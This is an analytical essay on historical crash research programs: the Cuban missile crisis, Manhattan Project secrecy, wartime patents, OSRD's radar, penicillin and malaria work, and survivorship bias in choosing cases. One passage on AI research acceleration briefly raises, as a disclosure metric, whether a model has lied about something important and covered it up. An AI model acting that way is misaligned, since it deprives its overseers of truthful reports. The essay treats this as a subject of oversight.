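Kennedy had already mentioned both concessions on 18 October. He told his advisers that withdrawing the missiles from Turkey was the only offer that could give Khrushchev a way out. Two days earlier he had said that it would be dangerous for the US to put such missiles in Turkey, and an adviser had to remind him that it already had. Later on 18 October he told the Soviet foreign minister that he would have been glad to promise not to invade Cuba, but that the arms shipments had changed the situation. The terms of the settlement were therefore available early, and the following days gave both governments time to signal, apply pressure and decide that they could accept those terms.

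### What could be done in days

The advisers gave rough estimates of how long different steps would take:

| Step | Time needed | What already existed |
|---|---|---|
| Get a coded reply from Khrushchev | 5 to 6 hours | Embassies and codes |
| Launch a prepared air strike after a decision | 24 hours | Trained pilots and target folders |
| Examine film from six U-2 flights | 36 to 48 hours | Planes, analysts and pictures of Soviet sites |
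| Get regional approval for a blockade | 2 to 3 days or more | A treaty among American states |
| Invade after the first air strike | 7 to 10 days | A war plan for 250,000 troops |

Even interpreting the photographs depended on years of earlier work. Analysts recognized the sites because they had spent about eight years studying similar ones in the Soviet Union. They also had technical information from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who spied for the West. The six flights produced 28,000 feet of film, which, enlarged, made a strip 100 miles long and 20 feet wide.

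The Soviets arrested Penkovsky on 22 October, and the US could not recruit a similar source in a few days. When Taylor asked about sending someone to look at the sites, the deputy head of the CIA replied that nobody could train a person and arrange an escape in 24 hours. Florida's air defenses were weak against low-flying planes. The military could move fighters there, but it could not build a new defense system before the crisis ended.

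People could still make useful new plans for existing forces. The military had prepared for a large attack on Cuba, but on the first evening it had no specific plan for hitting only the missiles and the places where warheads might be. McNamara called drawing one up "an easy job". Legal and naval staff planned the quarantine in a few days, using ships and a treaty that already existed.

Los Alamos, BP and the vaccine companies had roughly three to twelve months, long enough to build something new, test it and change it if necessary. In the days it had, Kennedy's group could choose among existing options, narrow them, put them in a better order and explain its intentions to Khrushchev. If none of those options had been good, a few more days of discussion would not have produced the missing technology or forces.

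### What the group did not know

Soviet nuclear warheads reached Cuba on 4 October, 12 days before the first meeting, and stayed until 1 December. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, reports in *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) that US intelligence never detected them there. The Soviets also had tactical nuclear weapons (shorter-range weapons for use in battle) on the island.

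McNamara had told the group on 18 October that every attack plan assumed Cuba had no operational nuclear weapons. If there was any possibility that it did, he said, the plans would have to change. The warheads may not have been ready to fire, but their presence was enough to undermine the assumption. More discussion did not correct this error because nobody had the necessary information. Kennedy decided against an invasion for other reasons.

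The group also struggled to understand why Khrushchev had sent the missiles. On the first day they suggested that he wanted a bargaining chip over Berlin or a cheap way to strengthen his nuclear forces. The National Security Archive says that later documents about Operation Mongoose, a secret US campaign against Castro, supported another explanation, that he wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion. The documents cast doubt on the account of Soviet motives shared by ExComm and Graham Allison's influential book on the crisis, which Allison later revised with Zelikow. At the end of the first evening's meeting, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had asked him to approve new sabotage in Cuba, but nobody connected this with the question of Khrushchev's motives that they had just discussed. Khrushchev may have had several motives, and Stern also gives weight to the activation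 of the missiles in Turkey.

The US Navy used signaling depth charges to make Soviet submarines surface, without knowing that they carried nuclear torpedoes (Burr and Blanton, 2002, *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*). One of the submarines, B-59, came close to using its nuclear torpedo on the night of 27 October, after American tactics blinded and disoriented the captain and he panicked, according to documents described in History News Network's *Newly Translated Documents Give Fuller Picture of Nuclear Danger*. ExComm could not have weighed this risk when it chose the quarantine, although Robert Kennedy had warned on the first day that a blockade might mean sinking Soviet submarines.

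### What the memoirs got wrong

For years, much of what people knew about the meetings came from Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days* (1969). It correctly describes an early feeling that an air strike was the only choice. But it presents him as an opponent of military action and says he suggested ignoring Khrushchev's second letter and answering the first. Stern writes that this story was meant to hide the trade over Turkey. A reader who believed it would conclude that President Kennedy had won by refusing a demand that he had in fact accepted.

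The memoir also wrongly says that President Kennedy had ordered the Jupiters out of Turkey before the crisis. He had discussed removing them but never gave the order, and the US was due to hand one site to Turkish control in the month of the crisis. Rusk attended 19 of the 20 recorded meetings, though the memoir describes him as frequently absent.

Stern calls Robert Kennedy hawkish from the first day to the last. The tapes support this for the first day, when he wondered whether the US should "get it over with" and even whether it could find a pretext for war. On 18 October, he supported Ball's objection to a surprise attack but also complained that a blockade would be "a very slow death". Robert Lovett, a former defense secretary, later recalled that Kennedy favored a less violent first step that evening. Lovett had kept notes, but his memory is not fully reliable. He said he had urged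 a quarantine himself, whereas President Kennedy, dictating that night, described him as unconvinced that any action was desirable. Overall, Robert Kennedy seems to have been aggressive often but not consistently.

McNamara is also hard to classify. On 18 October he called for nothing short of an invasion, as Stern notes, but by the end of the same meeting he was defending a blockade and objecting that an air strike would kill Russians. Most participants were changing their minds, though their later accounts tend to obscure this.

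### How much was luck?

A peaceful ending is weak evidence that Kennedy chose well. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an air strike had a 30% chance of leading to nuclear war and the quarantine had a 10% chance. Peace would then follow the worse choice 70% of the time and the better choice 90% of the time. The outcome we saw would be only

0.90 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1.3

times as likely after the better choice. To judge the decision, it is more useful to ask what the group knew and whether its plan left room for mistakes. The quarantine does well on that test because it killed nobody at the start and Kennedy could adjust it ship by ship. An invasion could have met nuclear weapons that its planners had assumed were not there.

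The danger aboard B-59 shows that even the more cautious choice depended partly on luck, though how much is uncertain. Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on B-59, reportedly helped stop the captain from firing a nuclear torpedo. In 2002 Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, said that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", as reported in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. Stronger versions of the claim still circulate, such as the headline of Space Daily's *The Soviet naval officer who refused to fire his nuclear torpedo* (2026), which says he is why most people alive today exist.

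Arkhipov described the incident at a conference in 1997, and the National Security Archive says he implicitly confirmed that the captain could have used the torpedo. This does not prove that the captain would have fired without Arkhipov there, or that the US would have responded with an all-out nuclear attack. Still, a few exhausted men had the means to start a nuclear exchange, and neither Kennedy nor his advisers knew it.

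A government that avoids such crises also depends less on luck. In *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, Schwarz (2013) endorses Stern's conclusion that the Kennedy administration bore a substantial share of the responsibility for this one. McNamara, who had helped turn the discussion toward a quarantine, later challenged the whole idea of crisis management, according to the CWIHP Bulletin (2024), a journal of Cold War history.

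## Whether secrecy speeds up or slows down urgent research

Kennedy's advisers met in secret for six days, which gave them time to decide against an air strike before Khrushchev or the public could react. Secrecy is harder to judge in research, partly because the word covers three policies. A project can hide its results from rivals who might copy them, or hide its existence from the public and most politicians. It can also compartmentalize, giving each worker only the information their task requires. The Manhattan Project did all three, and they had quite different effects on its speed.

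### Keeping results from Germany

Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and transferred his patent application to the British Navy to keep it secret. After news of fission came out in January 1939, Fermi, Oppenheimer and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie all had the same idea within about a week. Szilard tried to stop other physicists from publishing it. He persuaded Fermi to keep quiet, but Joliot-Curie's team published papers in March and April. A week after the second paper, German officials held a secret meeting on fission and started a project in the war office.

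Szilard had more success keeping later results secret. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. Fermi found that graphite would work, and Szilard talked him out of publishing. German scientists had also measured graphite, perhaps with impure samples, and wrongly rejected it. They never discovered their error and relied instead on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. British scientists made the same mistake about graphite, but the Americans corrected them.

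This is good evidence for sharing research with allies and hiding it from enemies, but it doesn't prove that Szilard's campaign held Germany back. Ord points out that Soviet physicists published the correct graphite result in an American journal in 1940, and that nobody who needed it seems to have noticed. A paper by Fermi might have attracted more attention. Szilard also stopped an American physicist from publishing the idea of a plutonium bomb, which American scientists had worked out by May 1940, but German scientists reached it independently that July. Withholding these papers did the Allies very little harm, so it was probably worth doing even if the benefit was small.

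### Keeping colleagues apart

Groves applied similar rules to the whole project. He banned even publications that merely drew attention to the work, because he thought enemy agents could learn a great deal by combining scraps of published information, according to *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025), a blog post that quotes his memoir.

Groves used compartmentalization inside the project for the same reason, but he also believed that it saved time. The Nuclear Museum quotes his instruction to "Stick to your knitting!" People who did not know about other parts of the project could not spend their days discussing them. Goldberg (1995) explains in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves considered the scientists crucial but saw their work as one of many components. The rule probably did little harm to the work of most people on the project, since somebody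 pouring concrete at Oak Ridge did not need to understand implosion. In Ord's terms, compartmentalization suits work that is mostly grind much better than work that depends on insight.

Groves later testified that anyone who thought something would delay the project by even a day was supposed to telephone him directly, bypassing all normal channels. This could catch delays that the rule might hide, but only if people knew enough to recognize a problem.

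Staff at the Oak Ridge uranium plant did not always know enough to work safely. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, described one case in a talk some 30 years later. The Army had told the plant roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, and staff assumed that smaller amounts were safe. But they were handling uranium dissolved in water, which slows neutrons, so a much smaller amount could start a chain reaction. Emilio Segrè noticed the danger on a visit. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to insist that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the people there understood the physics. The officer in charge thought for a few minutes and agreed. Feynman was a practiced storyteller, so the details may not be exact, but the danger was real. An accident could have killed workers with radiation and stopped production.

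Los Alamos had more open discussion from the start. A memo that Wellerstein reproduces in *Documents from Restricted Data* shows Oppenheimer looking for a middle ground between the free exchange his scientists wanted and Groves's rule. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, the resulting policy gave written documents to anyone who could work better with them, and the laboratory held a weekly colloquium on technical problems. Groves complained that people there talked too much about the overall project, and he and Oppenheimer agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from Chicago and Oak Ridge, even though Los Alamos badly needed that information.

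In return, Los Alamos accepted strict controls on contact with the outside. Guards patrolled the fences, censors read the mail, and residents at first could leave the area only in emergencies. The history of implosion suggests that open discussion inside the laboratory helped, though there was no similar laboratory without a colloquium to compare it with. Neddermeyer took up implosion after hearing about it in a lecture for new arrivals, more than a year before the project needed it.

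Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by 18 months, as Leviero reported in *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*. He said American scientists could have realized by the autumn of 1940 that a uranium bomb was practical, if they had been free to combine what they knew. British scientists, who had more freedom to talk, reached that conclusion in mid-1941. He guessed that with the earlier start, the first bomb would have been ready around the spring of 1944.

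Eighteen months seems too high an estimate of the delay. By Szilard's own dates, the Americans would have reached the conclusion about nine months earlier, and they would still have needed political approval, which was slow even after the British report arrived. Szilard had also clashed with Groves, though the delay he described happened before Groves took charge. Another of his examples supports both sides of the question. Security rules prevented American scientists from discussing plutonium production with Canadian colleagues, who then developed a better process on their own.

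### What Moscow learned anyway

The Manhattan Project's counterintelligence agents handled more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorized people and about 100 cases of suspected espionage, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Officials thought quick action had prevented spies from passing on "any substantial amount" of information, according to a 1944 internal history quoted in Aftergood's *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (2014).

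The Soviet Union received a summary of the British report in September 1941, at about the time American scientists learned of it. By one Soviet estimate, its spies eventually supplied 10,000 typed pages. Ord reports that historians often credit the spies with speeding up the Soviet bomb by one or two years. In 1943 the spies revealed that a reactor could run on natural uranium. Soviet physicists had thought this impossible because they had considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator. Once they knew it could be done, they found the right arrangement almost immediately.

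Two of the most valuable spies, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, were scientists at Los Alamos, where colleagues talked most freely. This supports Groves's worry. But stricter rules among scientists would not have stopped John Cairncross, who sent the British summary from a minister's private office. Excluding technicians from the colloquium did not stop David Greenglass, a machinist, from passing on details of the explosive lenses he worked on. Open discussion at Los Alamos probably sped up both the American bomb and the Soviet one. Whether it was worthwhile depends on whether the goal was to finish before the war ended or to stay ahead afterward.

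Secrecy could also alert rivals to a project. In 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that the names of prominent American physicists and chemists were disappearing from journals, and concluded that the US was working on a bomb. Windows on Theory notes that physicists in Germany and Japan drew the same conclusion, so the project was secret from the American public but not from the countries the US most wanted to hide it from.

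In August 1945 the U.S. government published a report on the bomb that was meant to establish what scientists could and could not discuss. The first version mentioned reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Officials removed the sentence from the second version. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and realized from the deletion that the problem was important.

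### A race with a program that Germany never built

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. By June 1942 Germany had decided against a full-scale program. Its physicists and armaments minister, Albert Speer, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too late to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers for other weapons. German scientists continued smaller experiments but never got a reactor to work. For most of the next three years, the Allies were racing against a program smaller than the one they feared.

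Secrecy on both sides contributed to this mistake, but so did a lack of effort. Ord finds it puzzling that the US and Britain spied so little on the German program, given how much trouble they took to sabotage its heavy water. The US sent agents to look for the program in Italy and then, after the landings in France in June 1944, ahead of the advancing troops. By then the huge American factories were mostly built. The Allies were right to take the danger seriously in 1941, since German chemists had discovered fission and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been a catastrophe. Good information in 1943 might have changed the argument for haste, though the war with Japan would still have been a reason to continue.

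Keeping the project secret from the public also narrowed the discussion of what to do with the bomb. Roosevelt reserved nuclear policy for a small committee, and Bush told the scientists not to discuss it. Ord calls this a large mistake because some of the best thinking about the bomb's consequences came from the scientists, while the politicians spent little time on it.

The US made another such error in the late 1950s, when officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Some intelligence estimates predicted several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961, but in 1961 analysts counted four. *Security Classification of Information* describes how the supposed "missile gap" became a major issue in the 1960 presidential election. Secret flights over the Soviet Union had produced evidence against the gap, but Nixon, the governing party's candidate, could not reveal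 it, and Kennedy, who had campaigned on the gap, won narrowly. Unlike the Allies in 1942, the US government had much of the evidence it needed, but secrecy kept that evidence from the people debating the issue.

### Eleven thousand secret patents

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) measured how wartime secrecy affected later invention. From July 1940, the US patent office could stop processing a patent application and order the inventor to keep it secret. Anyone who disobeyed risked prison, and inventors could not appeal the orders. The office issued about 11,200 of them, on inventions such as radar and synthetic rubber, and canceled nearly all those still in force in November 1945.

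Gross identified 8,475 of the secret applications, of which 6,353 became patents by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents because most stayed secret after the war. Secret patents were more important than average to begin with, so he could not simply compare them with public ones. Instead, he used the fact that the mass cancellation ended secrecy after different lengths of time. An invention from 1940 might have stayed secret for five years, and one from mid-1945 for only a few months. For each period, he compared how often later patents cited the secret patents and public patents of the same type and year.

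Among companies and inventors without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those from 1940. The gap was largest for citations from patents filed three or four years later, then faded. This suggests secrecy delayed a generation of follow-up inventions but did not cause people to forget the originals. Gross found no such effect for companies doing research for the war effort, which could get permission to share secret inventions with trusted partners.

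Companies that received many secrecy orders were also more likely to abandon the affected fields, and some stayed away until at least 1960. This mostly happened to small companies without a government customer. Gross also searched the catalogs of the chemical company DuPont for technical terms. About 10% of new chemical terms from ordinary patents appeared in them, but in 1944 and 1946 almost none of those from secret patents did. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

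The secrecy orders kept information hidden. New words from secret patents became noticeably more common in books and other patents only from 1945. The study can't show whether secrecy slowed the war effort, since it mostly measures what happened afterward. But the result for war contractors and the colloquium at Los Alamos both suggest that a project can avoid much of the harm from secrecy if it hides its work from outsiders but lets trusted people share it with each other.

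### The coronavirus genome

Openness had much clearer benefits in January 2020, when Chinese researchers published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus. Companies and laboratories worldwide could start on vaccines and tests without waiting for a sample of the virus or anyone's permission. If officials had kept the sequence secret for another month, vaccine designers elsewhere would have lost most of that month.

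Publishing the virus's genetic sequence carried little risk, because the virus was already spreading and could not respond to what people learned about it. By contrast, a German officer who learned that Bletchley Park was reading his messages could have changed the cipher. Although the vaccine companies were competing, the sequence helped all of them and gave none a lasting advantage. They were far less open about their manufacturing methods, because each could have lost an advantage by sharing them.

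### Who should hear that AI is accelerating?

A company that automates AI research would resemble both the virus researchers and the bomb project, because the rest of the world would need a warning but the same information might help rivals. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra worried that the leading company might keep its best systems for internal use and tell nobody how much they were speeding up its work. AI companies usually publish test scores when they release a product, so the scores don't cover more capable systems they haven't released.

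She wants companies to publish their best internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months. She also wants to know how many code changes AI both writes and reviews, how much faster researchers are making discoveries, and whether a model has ever lied about something important and covered it up. She thinks faster discovery would be the clearest sign of a takeoff, but also a late one.

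The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that companies could give such information confidentially to a government agency. Cotra thought that would be better than nothing but much worse than publishing it. She said nobody yet knows which measurements matter most, and an office of ten or even 50 people might not interpret them quickly or confidently enough. Even if it did, others might not listen. She compared the situation to the alarm over Covid, which needed a conversation across society. If the data were public, a well-known skeptic such as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan could examine them and say he had changed his mind. Rumors from San Francisco parties would not have the same effect on officials in Washington, London or Brussels.

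The security case against publication starts with the fact that an atomic bomb was possible at all, which Ord considers one of the most important atomic secrets. Governments hesitated to spend huge sums on something that might never work. Hiroshima showed that it did, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its program. An announcement that AI had taken over research at one company could similarly show every competitor and foreign government that the investment would pay off. Cotra acknowledged that companies face a commercial version of this problem, since reporting very fast progress invites imitators and reporting slow progress may drive away investors. A third party could publish combined figures, but with so few leading companies, people might guess whose they were.

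A confidential report would avoid some of this, if it stayed confidential. Ord guesses that even with Los Alamos-level security, key ideas would reach rivals between two months and two years after a breakthrough. A two-month delay would give little protection in a 12-month window, though a two-year delay would outlast it. Keeping feasibility secret also matters less now than it did in 1941, because the leading AI companies already expect to automate their research and are spending accordingly.

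Cotra therefore has the stronger case for publishing how fast AI research is moving, as long as companies can withhold the methods behind it. Publishing the pace might also prevent another race against a lead that doesn't exist. If the lead were real, publishing would be more dangerous, because a government that learned it was six months behind might skip its own safety work to catch up.

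## How the choice of cases biases the lessons

The US government published an official account of the atomic bomb within a week of first using it. Governments have much less reason to publicize a secret project that failed, and people tend to stop discussing even public failures after a few years. Someone who learns about crash programs from popular histories and political speeches will hear mostly about the ones that worked.

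Survivorship bias is the form of selection bias in which people remember successes and forget failures. A closely related mistake is selecting on the outcome, or choosing cases because of how they turned out. For example, a history of the great inventions of the Second World War may be a good book, but readers can't use it to work out how often wartime inventions fail, because it includes only those that succeeded.

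### Twenty imaginary programs

Suppose that governments have launched 20 crash programs and that eight succeeded, a success rate of 40%. People remember 90% of the successes but only 20% of the failures. On average they remember 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 successes and 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 failures, so the success rate among the programs they remember is

7.2 ÷ (7.2 + 2.4) = 75%.

Nobody has exaggerated anything, but crash programs now look nearly twice as reliable as they are.

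A reader could correct the error if they knew how much more memorable successes are than failures. In this example, people are 4.5 times as likely to remember a success as a failure, and 75% of the cases they remember are successes, or three for each failure. Dividing three by 4.5 gives two successes for every three failures, a true success rate of 40%. For real crash programs, nobody knows how much more memorable successes are. The same 75% would imply a true rate of 60% if successes were twice as memorable, and 23% if they were ten times as memorable.

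Forgetting failures also makes it harder to tell why programs succeed. Suppose six of the eight successes had a single powerful leader. Someone who studied only those eight might conclude that a crash program needs one. But if nine of the 12 failures also had one, the share is 75% in both groups, and the comparison shows no link between having such a leader and succeeding. Ord suggests that the leadership of Groves and Oppenheimer may have been the most important individual contribution to the atomic bomb. To test that, we would also need to know how good the leaders of failed programs were.

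The failures of the polio and swine flu vaccination programs are famous because they hurt people. The failures most likely to be forgotten are programs that spent a few years and a lot of money and then quietly stopped.

### Five countries and one bomb

All five major powers in the Second World War tried to develop an atomic bomb, which Ord calls "something of a natural experiment". A sample of everyone who tried is at least not picked for success. The US finished during the war, and the other four did not:

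| Country | Political commitment | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Moderate from 1940 | Factories and workers already committed to the war; a wrong measurement of graphite, which the Americans corrected |
| Germany | Moderate from 1939, with no full-scale program | The same graphite error, never corrected; scarce heavy water; a poor reactor layout |
| Soviet Union | Official program from 1939, cut back in 1941, moderate from 1943 | The German invasion; very little uranium; a mistaken belief that reactors needed enriched uranium |
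| Japan | Moderate from 1941, with about 100 researchers | Too little uranium |

Britain chose to pool its work with the Americans, so its program merged into the successful one rather than failing. In 1943, the Soviet program had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff, and it had a couple of tonnes of uranium when a graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes.

Germany came close to a working reactor despite its lack of commitment. The best layout, which Szilard found in July 1939, places lumps of uranium at regular intervals inside the moderator. German physicists mostly experimented with layers instead. They first tried separate lumps in February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived, and came very close to a self-sustaining reaction.

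The German and American nuclear programs both made scientific mistakes, but someone who studied only the German program might conclude that such mistakes caused its defeat. The Americans were wrong about fast neutrons and centrifuges. They could recover because British allies pointed out the first error and because they were also funding other ways to separate uranium. Nobody corrected Germany's graphite measurement.

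The comparison also suggests that a large political commitment was necessary, since only the US made one. But commitment is hard to separate from the other causes, because governments spend more on projects they expect to succeed, as Germany's decision against a full-scale program illustrates.

The success rate depends on which projects are counted. It is one out of one if only full crash programs count, since the US ran the only one, and one out of five if every serious attempt counts. Counting only lavishly funded projects can bias the result, even though the rule looks neutral, because it tends to exclude projects that already looked unpromising.

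The number of successes also depends on the deadline. With a deadline of 1952, three of the five succeeded, because the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain tested one in 1952. Britain gave its results to the US, and Soviet spies took results from both, so the five were not independent trials. Even if they had been, one success in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to over 70%.

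### Two thousand research contracts

The US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) offers a much larger sample. Vannevar Bush and a few other scientists persuaded Roosevelt to create its predecessor in June 1940, a year and a half before the US entered the war. OSRD paid universities and companies to do research on weapons, communications and military medicine. Sampat (2022), in *Second World War and the direction of medical innovation*, counts 2,254 contracts with 461 contractors, though Gross and Sampat elsewhere give more than 2,500 contracts. OSRD spent $536 million, less than a third of the cost of the atomic bomb. It also managed the early research on the bomb until the Army took over in 1943.

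*Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) describes radar as one of the main successes of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). In the autumn of 1940, British scientists brought the United States the cavity magnetron, a device that made powerful short-wave radar possible. A new laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began work that November and was testing radar sets from the roof by January. It grew from perhaps 20 scientists to more than 4,000 staff, and by 1945 the military had bought over $3 billion worth of radar. Another OSRD program produced a fuze that made artillery shells explode near their targets.

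Penicillin is the best-known medical success of the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). British researchers had purified the drug but could not make enough for human trials. In the spring of 1942, the US had enough to treat one patient. OSRD's medical committee persuaded reluctant companies to take part, passed information among them and organized the clinical trials, while another agency oversaw the large factories. By June 1945, manufacturers were making nearly 650 billion units a month, enough to treat some 650,000 people at about a million units each.

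The same committee also paid for a second penicillin program, which failed.

### The penicillin program that people forgot

The committee's leaders expected chemical synthesis to be cheaper and more practical than producing penicillin from mold. Nine companies, two universities and the Department of Agriculture joined the effort, and some scientists promised results within months. The researchers first had to work out the molecule's structure, which proved surprisingly difficult. They also had too little penicillin to experiment on, and British and American teams did not share enough information. Once the mold-grown drug was plentiful, the government shut the program down.

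In *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II*, Swann (1983) found that almost all histories of penicillin neglected the effort to synthesize it. That effort had the same sponsor and deadline as the program the histories cover, and several of the same companies, so its neglect is an unusually clear case of survivorship bias.

Swann also describes a mistake much like Germany's with graphite. Oxford chemists got a positive test for sulfur in a substance they had made by breaking down penicillin, but left sulfur out of their formulas. He suggests that they may have trusted earlier papers, which wrongly said that penicillin contained none. Urgency may make such errors last longer, because rechecking a published result looks like a waste of time.

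The failed program may have slowed the successful one too. Companies were reluctant to build mold-growing factories that chemical synthesis might soon make obsolete. The main objection to parallel approaches is usually their cost, but here one approach may have discouraged investment in another. Bush still thought that "no leads should be neglected", and he was probably right, since nobody knew in 1942 which method would work. The synthesis research also helped chemists develop partly synthetic penicillins in the 1950s.

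### Fourteen thousand antimalarials

Japan's seizure of Java in 1942 cut off nearly all of the US supply of quinine, the standard treatment for malaria. OSRD's medical committee spent more on its malaria division than on any other. It supported tests of more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. The search led to chloroquine, which became a very important malaria drug after the war but came too late to help the troops.

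The drug soldiers actually took was atabrine, which German chemists had developed and which was sold in the US before the war. Soldiers disliked its side effects, and nobody knew whether these came from the drug itself or from the way American companies made it. Researchers studied its purity, worked on the dose and established by 1943 that it was safe and effective. General Douglas MacArthur then more or less ordered his troops to take it, and malaria had fallen sharply by 1944.

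Researchers in the malaria program did not find a new drug soon enough for use in the war, but they did answer a narrower question about an old drug in time. Whether the program as a whole succeeded depends on whether its purpose was to find a new drug or to keep soldiers healthy.

Gross and Sampat (2025), in *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, examine records of all 590 medical contracts and call the program's wartime results mixed. They also report that American military deaths from disease fell from about one for every death from injury in the First World War to one for every 14 in the Second. The program probably contributed to this fall, but the comparison overstates its effect because the 1918 flu pandemic raised disease deaths in the First World War.

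Their main finding is that research and new drugs grew rapidly after 1945 in the fields that the program had supported. This is a real benefit of crash research, but it would not help someone who needs an answer before a window closes. To get a wartime success rate from a full list of contracts, someone would also have to decide what each contract was supposed to achieve and whether it did so in time.

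### What OSRD could take for granted

Conant, one of OSRD's leaders, wrote in 1947 that time had limited what was possible, and that "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account". He added that advances in pure science mostly stopped during the war. Fission was a partial exception, because OSRD paid for fundamental research when the possible reward was large enough.

The programs fit Conant's account fairly well. Scientists already understood the principles of radar, atabrine already existed, and Alexander Fleming had reported on penicillin in 1929. The chemists trying to synthesize penicillin did not know its structure, a basic fact that a deadline could not supply. But Conant's rule is not absolute. Chloroquine shows that a broad search can find something valuable without much theory, although that search took too long.

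Gross and Sampat list other advantages that a future program may not have. The US economy was working at full strength, unlike Britain's or Germany's. OSRD had a head start on the war, and American research was small enough for Bush and his friends to identify most of the best people themselves. They write that OSRD might not have succeeded without such advantages.

They think its methods suit urgent problems where the government is the final buyer and controls how people use the result, and where people can say clearly which technologies they need. They doubt the methods would be enough when users are many and varied, as with climate change, or when the public has to change its behavior.

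These conditions are sensible, but the evidence for them comes from one organization that mostly succeeded. Gross and Sampat acknowledge that nobody can say for certain which of its features were essential. They also rely heavily on accounts by participants, some of whom had policies to promote, as they warn in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (2022).

### Cancer and HIV

Gross and Sampat note that calls for a war on cancer cited the Manhattan Project as a model. Campaigners had urged the country to conquer cancer by its 200th birthday in 1976, and President Richard Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. But the age-adjusted US cancer death rate kept rising until about 1991.

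In April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS, the virus now called HIV. She hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. The first American trial in people began in 1987, so her forecast about testing was only a little optimistic. But 40 years after her announcement, there was still no licensed HIV vaccine.

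Money and urgency could not make up for what researchers did not know. Cancer is many diseases, and in 1971 scientists had only begun to learn which genes drive them. HIV mutates quickly and inserts its genes into the DNA of the cells it infects, so a vaccine has to stop it very early. Almost nobody clears the infection naturally, which left vaccine designers without a successful immune response to copy. By contrast, most people recovered from Covid-19, and vaccine designers already knew how to lock the virus's spike protein in the right shape.

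A deadline can lead people to run steps at the same time and pay for factories early, which helps when they can list the remaining steps. The cancer and HIV researchers could not list theirs, so a forecast of two or five years was little more than a hope. Both efforts still produced a great deal over several decades, including treatments that keep people with HIV alive.

### The objection to new Manhattan Projects

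Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, has a different complaint about the use of famous successes. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), he observes that someone calls for a new Manhattan Project almost every week, for causes ranging from fusion power to nutritional supplements. Most of these people seem to mean a large government investment, and he thinks they leave out the secrecy that shaped everything about the original.

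Bush told Roosevelt that defending the budget before Congress would ruin secrecy, and officials turned away politicians who asked questions. Bush had guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million, but it cost about five times as much, and few people outside the project could object. The project began as protection against a German bomb and ended with the US using the weapon first, against Japan. When scientists in Chicago tried to start a discussion of this change in purpose, nobody in power took them seriously.

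A crash program could still succeed at its technical task, but Wellerstein argues that success makes people forget the downsides of how it was achieved. He would accept another Manhattan Project only against a threat as grave as a Nazi atomic bomb. Hammond and others who want one for AI could reply that they are responding to a threat that grave. But much of Hammond's project would also be secret, so he would still have to explain who could check the budget or object if the purpose changed.

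Wellerstein suggests the Apollo moon program and the Human Genome Project as less troubling models, but both are also successes. He says people invoke the war on cancer less often because cancer still kills so many people that the program looks like a failure, even though many cancers are now treatable.

### How the same history gives different forecasts

Imagine an official who wants to know whether a new crash program will meet its deadline. She could get almost any answer from the cases above:

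| Reference class | Met the deadline | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The US atomic bomb | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| All five wartime bomb programs | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| OSRD's work on radar, fission, penicillin and malaria, counting each problem once | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| The same work, counting both penicillin programs and separating atabrine from the search for a new drug | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Synthetic penicillin, a cancer cure by 1976 and an HIV vaccine | 0 of 3 | 0% |

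The third and fourth rows describe the same events. Counting by problem shows whether somebody found an answer, while counting by approach shows how often a particular idea worked. The first count may be more useful if the official can fund several approaches, but if she has only one idea, she should look at the second.

The last row is as biased as the first because it contains only failures. A skeptic who cites cancer and HIV is selecting on the outcome, just like an enthusiast who cites the bomb and the Covid vaccines. Each can give a reason to dismiss the other's cases, much like the two camps Cotra described in the dispute over economic growth. The official could make progress by asking which features separate the rows. In these cases, the state of basic knowledge at the start seems to predict success better than the amount of money or urgency, though there are far too few cases to be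 sure.

### Building a fairer sample

Someone who wants a more reliable success rate could follow a few rules:

1. Decide which programs qualify using only facts available when they began. For example, include every research project to which a national government gave top priority and a deadline of less than five years.
2. Start from a list that someone made at the time for another purpose, such as OSRD's contracts or the more than 70 vaccine candidates that US government scientists first considered in 2020.
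3. Define success and the deadline before looking at results, and count problems separately from approaches.
4. Collect the same information about failures as about successes, including what people knew at the start and how they could test an answer.
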